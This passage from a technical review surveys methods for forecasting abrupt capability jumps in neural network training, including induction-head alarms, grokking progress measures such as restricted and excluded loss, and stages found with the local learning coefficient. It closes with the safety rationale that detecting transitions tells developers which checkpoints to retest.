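In the study's favour, Howe set conditions in advance under which a claim would fail, and reports that four were met. Three concern the grokking half of the study, where the forecasts did much worse, and the fourth is the failed search for a setting that controls the gap. Howe also designed the language on which the simple alarm failed, an experiment that someone trying to protect a result would probably not have run.

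The test's narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the number of authors. It covers one capability with an unusually well-understood circuit, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The results are good evidence that a jump can be forecast under these conditions, but they provide little information about how often such conditions exist elsewhere.

### What a frontier developer would lack

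For most abilities that worry developers, no one has identified a precursor, and Howe's scoring method can compare candidates but not find them.

Blocked runs are also harder to make with real text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came closest at scale in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings, but left out of the loss the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control run that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens they left out, not how many.

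The block was only partial. The abrupt change disappeared, but fewer and weaker induction heads still formed, and copying accuracy at the end of training was 66% below the ordinary model's. Near-matches, which are different tokens with similar meanings, such as "National" with and without a leading space, are one way the signal can still get through. A stricter version that also left out near-matches cut copying accuracy by 89%, but it ignored more than half of all tokens. Whether an alarm in such a run is false therefore depends on the threshold the developer sets for having the capability.

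In the same experiment, the model that was blocked from going through the induction jump still learned to do tasks from a few examples when the answer was not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. It learned to do this at about the same time as the ordinary model.

Failure can be harder to notice when researchers block the architecture instead of the data. Li trained small models while penalising the forms of attention that they normally use to build the circuit. Every penalty delayed the circuit, but none prevented it. In the most extreme case, the average formation time rose from 600 steps to 1,740. If Li had stopped those runs at step 1,000, the penalty would have appeared to prevent the circuit.

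Finally, a frontier developer has only one run, whereas Howe's interval of 1.11 to 1.36 came from 80. Howe advises anyone using the method to measure their own interval. Repeated runs of small language models are already public, including 45 that *PolyPythias* (2025) added to the Pythia collection. The small Pythia models that never learned to continue a repeated sequence could help estimate a false-alarm rate without any blocking, although their training may simply have stopped too early. But the largest *PolyPythias* model has only 410 million weights. Howe's results also imply that a developer would have to recheck the calibration after any change of settings that moves the jump, and frontier developers tend to change settings with every new model.

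## Grokking: progress hidden behind a flat test score

The previous-token head was an early warning sign because it formed before the ability that depends on it. Small networks trained on arithmetic show a similar but much longer gap. Their test scores can stay low for thousands of steps while the calculation that will eventually solve the task develops inside them.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its name. When a network groks, it quickly memorizes its training examples but does badly on the examples held back for testing. Much later, often abruptly, it becomes good at those too. Power and colleagues saw this on small sets of artificially generated equations, and smaller sets required longer training. Some researchers also use the word for long plateaus in reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

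### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of the flat stretch in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 weights on addition modulo 113, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Every step used all the training pairs, so each step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The optimizer applied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

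By analysing the weights, the researchers found that the finished network adds numbers by turning them into angles. It first places each number a on a circle at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the point as a sine and a cosine. The middle of the network combines the points for a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines, which gives the point for a + b. For each candidate answer c, the output layer then computes

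cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 if c is correct and smaller for every other c.

A single value of k, called a frequency, separates some answers poorly. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

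Keeping only these five frequencies in the output lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the last-layer directions that carry them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the run and measure how much of it was already in place. They defined two measures:

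- Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the waves that belong to the solution at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the trigonometric solution becomes good enough to answer alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the output loses the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so deleting five does them little harm. The loss rises once the network relies on the trigonometric solution instead.

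These measures split the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit forms well before the test score rises. Until cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers, they still contribute to the output and make it wrong on unseen pairs. Weight decay favours the circuit because it solves the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other pressure against large weights, the networks did not grok.

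Excluded loss begins to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops, which is 85% of the training time leading up to the drop. This warning wasn't available during the run, because calculating excluded loss requires five frequencies that were identified from the finished network. Guessing them in advance would have meant choosing among 3.8 million possible sets of five from 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This measure needs less hindsight, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, as the test loss dropped.

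Even with the right frequencies, a change in these measures does not show when the jump will come. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same measures to group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Circuit formation began around epoch 2,200, not much later than in the addition network, but continued until epoch 87,000. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will come.

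### Parity: progress without an answer key

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied a task in which partial knowledge seems to be worthless. Each example is a string of n values, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at k fixed positions, which the network has to find. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a guess with two of the three positions right predicts the label no better than a coin toss.

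Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that training finds the answer by random search, even though the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops, as it would in a random search. A random search is most likely to succeed at the start, yet they saw no early successes in a million training runs. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different examples took similar times. A random search should also be faster in a wider network, which makes more guesses at once, but the gains from width levelled off.

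What happens instead is that each update favours the relevant positions very slightly, and the advantage accumulates. The researchers proved this for a simplified network that splits the inputs into k blocks, each with one relevant input, and multiplies the weighted sums of the blocks. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, much as each part speeds up the others in the toy model of Singh and colleagues. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight at time t is 1/(1 − t), where t = 1 marks the end of the process. If each block also has 100 irrelevant inputs, the accuracy is roughly:

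| Time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 98% | 50 | 100% |

Halfway through, the weight has doubled and accuracy has risen by 0.2 percentage points, which few tests would detect.

In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose during the plateau, and it distinguished networks that were learning a parity from networks trained on noise. Unlike restricted loss, this measure requires no knowledge of the solution. But it works because the network is learning only one thing, whereas in a language model learning thousands of things at once, some weights are always changing.

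### Signals that do not need the solution

Developers already log the training loss, so checking it for a warning sign would take almost no extra work. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on addition modulo 97. They noticed that the loss oscillated in runs that later grokked. To measure this, they filtered out the slow trend from the first 400 steps and calculated the energy of the remaining oscillations. When they varied the learning rate and weight decay, the settings with the most energy early on broadly matched those with high test accuracy after 10,000 steps. In one run they show, the model generalized after about 7,000 steps, so the sign would have come about 6,600 steps earlier.

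The method forecasts whether a run will grok, but not when. It also compares different settings, whereas a developer partway through a run needs to know about that one. Howe points out that nobody had scored such signals at a controlled false-alarm rate. Notsawo and colleagues mainly wanted to save computing time by stopping hopeless runs early, and a rough sign may be good enough for that.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports longer leads from a signal called the commutator defect. Software takes two random batches, A and B, and updates a copy of the weights on A and then on B. It updates a second copy in the opposite order and compares the results:

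defect = distance between the two results / (size of first update on A × size of first update on B)

If the gradient were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference, so a large defect means the loss surface is strongly curved. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its initial value and a fixed minimum. Xu tested the alarm on modular arithmetic, on the nesting depth of brackets, and on SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The models had between 150,000 and 1.5 million weights. At the slowest learning rates, the alarm went off within the first 5% of the time to grokking.

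These percentages are less impressive than they look, because an alarm that always goes off early will have a long lead in any slow run. On SCAN, every alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. In two runs with the same settings, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The alarm may also go off in networks that never grok. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature in such networks grew 30- to 50-fold, well over the tenfold rise that the alarm requires, though the fixed minimum might have prevented some of these false alarms.

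Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested a score for how periodic the hidden units are at any frequency, as a natural substitute for restricted loss. The score rose before grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked. They also tracked the effective rank of the weights, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. In their transformers, effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy had reached 95%, too late to serve as a warning.

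### Gradual build-up or chance escape

Whether a precursor exists depends on what happens inside the network during the plateau. If structure builds up gradually, researchers can in principle measure it. But the network may instead be stuck in a valley of the loss surface until random noise pushes it out. This noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch, so it is stronger with small batches, and a high learning rate amplifies it.

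Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue for the second account. They borrow a law from physics for particles that escape over an energy barrier:

ln(average waiting time) = constant + E × (batch size / learning rate)

Here E is the height of the barrier, up to a constant factor. The law gives only the average wait, so a developer could know that average precisely and still have no warning of the jump. Suppose the average is 5,000 steps and escape is equally likely at every step. One run in twenty will then escape within about 260 steps, and one in twenty will still not have escaped after 15,000. A run that has already waited 10,000 steps is no closer to escaping than one that has just begun.

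Ersoy and Wiesner tested the law on linear networks with 170 weights and data with two features to learn. They first trained a network under a penalty on large weights strong enough to suppress one feature, then lowered the penalty to a level at which both were worth learning. The network stayed stuck for about 5,500 epochs. When they varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the average time to escape closely followed the predicted straight line, with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they varied the learning rate only tenfold and never changed the batch size. They also had to trap the network deliberately, because from random starting weights it learned both features in about ten epochs.

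The two accounts make different predictions:

| | Gradual build-up | Chance escape |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the network during the plateau | Steady change | Fluctuation around one state |
| Waiting times in repeated runs | Few very early successes | Widely spread, with many early successes |
| Same starting weights, different batches | Similar waits | Unrelated waits |
| Much lower learning rate | Wait grows roughly in proportion | Wait grows exponentially |

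On arithmetic tasks, the evidence favours gradual build-up. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked even though they used all the training data at every step, which left no batch noise to push it over a barrier. Xu found that the wait before grokking in modular arithmetic is inversely proportional to the learning rate. On SCAN, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 lengthened the average wait about fourfold. The next tenfold cut lengthened it 17-fold, whereas under the escape law the factor would have been more than a million. This is only a rough test, because Xu had just one to three runs at each rate and used a different optimizer from Ersoy and Wiesner.

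Howe's induction runs do not fit chance escape either. If chance escape caused the jump, smaller batches should shorten the wait because they are noisier, but halving the batch size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the jump. Chance escape may still occur elsewhere, since Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that "grokking" covers several different processes that look alike from outside.

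### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists also look for warnings of abrupt change, such as a clear lake turning murky or an ocean current collapsing. One of their main signs is critical slowing down, which they can look for without knowing much about the mechanism behind the change. A stable system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, but as it approaches a tipping point, the force that pulls it back weakens, so it recovers more slowly.

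If x is the distance from equilibrium, the simplest model is

rate of change of x = −r × x + random disturbances

where r is the strength of the pull. Recovery takes a time of about 1/r. The variance of x is proportional to 1/r, and the correlation between measurements one time unit apart is e^(−r). If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers can follow both quantities in an ordinary record of measurements, without disturbing the system themselves.

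Critical slowing down appears when an equilibrium gradually loses stability, usually because an outside condition drifts, such as the amount of nutrients in a lake. If a random shock pushes the system out of an equilibrium whose stability hasn't changed, the sign does not appear. In Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments, the penalty stayed constant while the network was stuck, so there is no reason to expect critical slowing down before the escape.

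Gradual build-up to a jump does not imply critical slowing down, because the network is moving steadily across a nearly flat region rather than staying near an equilibrium. Critical slowing down would be most likely before a jump caused by a slow change in the training conditions, such as a shift in the mix of data. The oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues measured look similar because they also raise the variance of the loss, but they come from the first 400 steps, thousands of steps before the jump, so they are not evidence of critical slowing down near it.

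### Howe's 466 grokking runs

Howe tested warnings of grokking in the same kind of way as the induction forecasts, using 466 existing runs. Some runs trained transformers on modular arithmetic, and the others trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits, in a setup based on *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which had produced grokking on images, language and molecules. In many runs, Howe had intervened in training, for example by holding the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) constant. The interventions changed the time of the jump by up to a factor of 100.

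On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several internal measurements worked well when the training recipe was familiar. Its median lead was 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the jump, with no false alarms on blocked runs. On new runs that Howe had registered in advance, the lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then calibrated the forecasters only on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The forecaster based on the weight norm lost all of its lead time, and the combined forecaster failed too. The interventions had disturbed the same measurements that kept the combined forecaster's false alarms low. A developer who tunes a monitor until it stops giving false alarms may therefore be making it depend on the current training recipe.

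A simpler probe, which measured only what the network had learned to represent, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning under the changed recipes, but it was prone to false alarms on blocked runs that resembled successful ones. Howe got better results by also requiring the weight norm to be in a range where generalization is possible. He took that range from earlier work on the mechanism rather than fitting it to these runs. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning, 53% of the delay, and missed no jumps.

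No forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms in the modular-arithmetic runs, even though researchers understand how networks solve this kind of task better than any other. In some blocked runs, the network had formed the relevant structure but still could not generalize. These runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jumps. Thresholds fitted on either digits or arithmetic did not work on the other.

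The longest lead in the study, 34,200 steps, came from a probe that needed no labels (information about the correct answers). A developer could use such a signal without knowing which ability to expect. But the probe failed Howe's preregistered confirmation test. It gave false alarms on new blocked runs, and a closer look at individual runs showed that it had mostly detected Howe's interventions rather than the approaching jump.

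### What arithmetic can show about language models

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is an edge case with little direct relevance to practical systems. It occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows, and attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. Researchers have produced it on images, but only by starting with unusually large weights. Grokking also looks sudden partly because researchers plot accuracy, and the loss often changes less abruptly.

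This is a good reason not to expect the full pattern in pretraining, where most of the text is new to the model. But the plateau and the jump do not depend on memorization. In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues used new examples at every step, so the network had nothing to memorize, and the loss still stayed flat before it dropped. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a delay, which is closer to the induction jump in language models.

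The arithmetic results show that a network can progress steadily while its test score stays flat, but not how often this happens in language models, where many circuits develop at once and a skill may draw on several of them. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one circuit, and they expect that larger models will require automated analysis and measures that are not tied to a single task. The next section includes a comparison of 53 candidate measures. Small tasks take little compute, so researchers can train as many blocked runs as they need to weed out such candidates. The periodicity score and Howe's unlabelled probe both looked promising until researchers tested them on networks that never grokked.

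## Stages of training found with the local learning coefficient

Developers can use restricted and excluded loss only if they already know which calculation the network will learn. Software can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) from the weights and the loss without this knowledge, so a developer could track it through any training run and look for changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They used the LLC to divide training into stages, most of which matched something the model was learning at the time.

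The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind.

### Complexity as volume

Some small changes to a network's weights raise the loss, while others make almost no difference. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all the weight settings near a minimum of the loss that stay within a tolerance ε of it. The volume of this set, V(ε), shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and the LLC describes how fast:

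V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^LLC

With a single weight w and a minimum at w = 0, the volume is the width of an interval. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Width for w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

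Each row tightens the tolerance 100-fold, which makes the interval for w² ten times narrower but the interval for w⁴ only about three times narrower. The w⁴ solution is simpler in the sense that it needs less precision. Lau and colleagues express the same idea by describing the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed error halves.

In simple cases, the contributions of separate weights add up. A weight with a quadratic effect on the loss adds 1/2, one with a quartic effect adds 1/4, and one with no effect adds 0. The LLC is therefore a little like half the number of weights the solution depends on. The steepness of the loss makes no difference, since 100w² also has an LLC of 1/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) supports this reading with experiments on the Pythia models, in which models with a higher LLC tended to be harder to compress.

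### Why the theory predicts jumps

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all possible settings and shifts that probability as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability near a given solution depends on the solution's free energy. Leaving out smaller terms:

free energy ≈ n × loss + LLC × log n

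The logarithm is natural, and solutions with lower free energy are more probable. While n is small, a simple solution can be more probable than a complex one despite having a worse loss. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so the solution with the better loss eventually becomes more probable.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but an LLC 50 units higher:

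| Examples seen (n) | B's advantage from lower loss | B's penalty for complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | A |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | Nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | B |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The odds go from about 100 to 1 in favour of A at 5,000 examples before the crossover to about 100 to 1 in favour of B at 5,000 examples after it. This change takes about 1.5% of the examples seen so far.

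This may explain capability jumps, but measuring the LLC is unlikely to give advance warning of them. A's LLC depends only on the shape of the loss around A, so it doesn't change as the switch approaches. Calculating when the switch will happen would require the loss and LLC of B, a solution the model has not reached yet.

### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. The software copies the checkpoint and lets the copy wander. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards the original weights, and random noise. The estimate is then

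LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. If the copy can wander without doing much worse, the estimate is low. For the one-weight examples, a long walk with a negligible pull has an average loss of 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula returns 1/2 and 1/4 as it should.

The estimate depends on the step size, the strength of the pull, the value of nβ, and the number and length of the walks. Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways it can fail. If the steps down the loss are too large, the estimate diverges. If the step size is too small, the walk ends before the estimate settles. If the pull is too weak, the copy moves to a better solution nearby.

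Good settings also differ from case to case. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes for five experiments, and the largest is 300 times the smallest. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the researchers calibrated the sampler on single attention heads at one checkpoint and adjusted it by hand for larger parts. For the full model, they used a fifth of the step size and about eight times the pull.

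Hoogland and colleagues tuned the sampler for one of their models on final checkpoints, then checked the settings on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. A developer monitoring a live run doesn't have the final checkpoints yet, so they would have to tune on early ones without knowing whether the settings would keep working.

The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training is rarely at one. The estimates are still stable if the pull is strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues say that the theory does not yet explain why. The accuracy of the estimates is also hard to check. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the exact LLC can be calculated. On such networks, *From Global to Local* (2025) got the best results from samplers that adapt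 the step size for each weight.

No exact values of the local learning coefficient are available for transformers. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they have reason to think the estimates rank parts of a model correctly, with higher estimates for more complex parts. That is nearly enough for monitoring, which involves detecting changes rather than measuring exact values.

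### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two models. One was a language model with two attention-only layers and about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. Each of its prompts contained inputs x and outputs y related by a linear rule plus noise. The rule changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

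The LLC curve divided each run into five stages:

| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Began to use token positions, learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and later tokens became easier to predict |
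| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the last normalization layer fell to zero, and predictions for unusually large inputs got worse |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse of weights spread to earlier layers |
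| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

A boundary is a point where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling. To find these points, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the estimates from a run, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and looked for points where the slope was zero or close to it. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time axis, and how close to zero counts as flat.

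The stages were fairly consistent across five runs of the language model with different random seeds. The first four appeared in every run, and in three runs the last stage split in two. In the regression model, two of the four boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss curve. Measures of curvature, a more common way to describe the shape of the loss, showed only one of the four.

The match between stages and skills is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because the researchers drew the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes within each stage. A language model is always learning something, so a search with enough measures would probably find a change in almost any interval. The induction circuit is more convincing evidence. Other researchers had already described it, and its previous-token heads formed in one stage and its induction heads in the next.

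### Could anyone have called a boundary in time?

The language model's LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, just before the induction heads formed. Someone who spotted the start of the fall immediately would have had about 2,000 steps of notice, or nearly a quarter of the training time up to step 8,500. In practice the notice would be shorter, since a fall has to be larger than the noise to be recognisable. The published boundary at step 6,500 also comes from a curve fitted to the whole run, including later estimates.

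A fall in the LLC is not a reliable sign of a new ability. In the regression model, the LLC fell over the two stages in which the model lost robustness. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. Its LLC rose steeply while it learned to sort, levelled off, and fell later when the heads divided the range of numbers between them. The loss improved somewhat during that fall, but the model could already sort.

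The theory doesn't help tell them apart. The free-energy formula usually predicts a switch from a simpler solution to a more complex one with lower loss, so the LLC should rise. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the LLC may come from interactions between heads, but they leave a full explanation open.

Hoogland and colleagues also found an earlier sign that doesn't involve the LLC. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the token vectors. They report that this started before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns, and so earlier than the previous-token head that Howe used as an alarm. But they knew which heads to examine because they had seen what those heads became. To use this sign during training, a developer would have to track every pair of heads in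 different layers and find out how many pairs connect in this way without ever forming a circuit.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* derives another possible signal from the same theory, based on how the losses on different examples vary together during sampling. If the learner divides its probability between two solutions, p for one and 1 − p for the other, part of this covariance is proportional to p(1 − p). That part is largest when the two solutions are equally likely, so a peak could reveal a transition even if no one knows what the model is learning.

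In the switch between A and B above, B's share is about 1% when the crossover is 5,000 examples away. At that point, this part of the signal has reached only 4% of its peak, although less than 1% of the time to the switch is left. Howe's alarm typically went off with about 16% left.

The results for public Pythia models look more gradual than that. The influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to change at around step 128, well before step 512, where Li found the previous-token heads partly formed. It kept growing until about step 30,000. However, the researchers were looking for induction, and had sorted tokens into classes in advance, including one for tokens that complete a repeated pattern. They also set no threshold for counting the signal as an alarm.

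In the same work, the researchers gave repeated patterns more weight while training a small model. Induction heads formed much faster when they added the extra weight as the circuit was starting to form than when they added it earlier. Knowing when a circuit begins to form could therefore help a developer influence it, at least by speeding it up.

### The LLC of a single head

An LLC for the whole model combines the changes in all its parts. Wang and colleagues therefore defined a refined LLC, for which the sampler changes only the weights of one part, such as an attention head. They applied it to the same kind of two-layer language model.

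The curves for different heads started out alike and separated as training went on. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' jobs in the finished model. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower values than heads that had memorised many common word sequences.

The sampler can also use text that differs from the training data. The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. The researchers then removed each head in turn and found that the head with the higher LLC on code did more to predict patterns with punctuation and special characters.

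A developer monitoring a training run could use the refined LLC to detect a change in one head that the total would hide. They could also notice heads diverging without knowing what any of them does. But Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by their complete curves, so their result doesn't show how early the groups become recognisable. The number of estimates also grows quickly. One sweep in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* covered 144 parts of a model at 12 checkpoints, or 1,728 combinations.

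### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the average reward an agent earns and the best possible average. Its free-energy formula has the same form, so it also predicts that a simple strategy will dominate at first and a more complex, better one will later replace it.

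They tested this on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. In 25 runs with different seeds, the mouse typically went through three strategies:

| Strategy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Go to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
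| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each switch, regret dropped and the LLC rose sharply at the same time, so the LLC would have confirmed the jump but given no early warning of it. During the first strategy, the LLC stayed close to 28 in all the runs, as the theory implies. However, the researchers took only six estimates per strategy in each run, so they could have missed a short rise just before the mouse changed strategy.

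The order of stages was not fixed either. Raising the discount rate from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the penalty for taking longer to reach the cheese. With that change alone, runs went directly from the first strategy to the third. A developer who had learned from earlier runs to treat the second strategy as a warning would have had no warning in these runs.

### A comparison of 53 measures

Researchers have proposed many other measures that need no knowledge of the task, but have mostly tested them one at a time. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares 53 of them, including the LLC.

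The comparison uses hidden Markov models, which represent a run as passing through a few hidden states, with the measurements in each state scattered around typical values. Fitting such a model to the recorded measurements estimates when the run changed state. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) had already applied this method to modular addition and parity. On modular addition, some runs finished thousands of epochs before others and took a shorter route through the states.

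In the new comparison, networks learned either modular addition or a multilingual version of it. The researchers controlled how much the jumps overlapped in time by changing the amount of data in each language. The three measures that did well most consistently were the LLC, prediction entropy, and the effective dimension of the model's activations. Prediction entropy describes how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions the activations use.

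All 53 measures became worse at recovering the phases once the jumps overlapped. The hidden Markov model also did worse when the researchers fitted it to validation accuracy, which directly records what the network can do. They take this as a hint that some of the failure comes from their method rather than the measures. A better method might separate overlapping jumps, but nobody has yet shown that these measures can do so, and overlap is likely in a large language model.

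The LLC may not be worth the extra work, because prediction entropy was also among the best measures and needs only the model's outputs on some test inputs, with no sampling and no settings to tune. The comparison covers only recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether any of the measures gives advance notice.

### Model size and cost

The largest models in this work are far bigger than those in which researchers have found stages. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* includes LLC estimates at several checkpoints for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, more than 2,000 times the size of Hoogland and colleagues' language model. The paper's purpose was to compare the LLC with compressibility, and it doesn't show that the LLC can find jumps at that scale.

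Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-weight language model took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Using fewer walks on Google's TPU processors, Hoogland and colleagues reduced this to about two hours per run. They found that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as it does for a training step.

Their full settings give a rough idea of how much compute a frontier developer would need. Each checkpoint needed 20 walks of 200 steps, with 100 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens per step, or about 410 million tokens in all. A sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step on the same batch. For Olmo 3, 410 million tokens is about 51 training steps, or five minutes of the cluster's time. Estimating the coefficient every 1,000 steps would add about 5% to the compute used for pretraining.

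That is practical, and five minutes is short enough to leave time to react. But the calculation assumes that 200 steps are enough for a model 10,000 times larger. If each walk had to be 20 times longer, measuring would take as much compute as training.

### The safety argument for watching transitions

Many of the researchers behind this work belong to Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms in networks during training. They call the field developmental interpretability, and Wang and colleagues compare it to embryology. The way an organism develops limits what the adult can look like, so watching a network develop should likewise help explain the finished model.

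Elliott and colleagues explain that this could matter for safety because an agent may replace its whole strategy if learning goes through transitions. A safety test from earlier in training may then no longer apply. People often assume instead that later versions of an agent refine earlier ones, in which case developers could learn a good deal about the finished agent by testing it partway through training. A developer who could detect transitions would know which checkpoints to test again.

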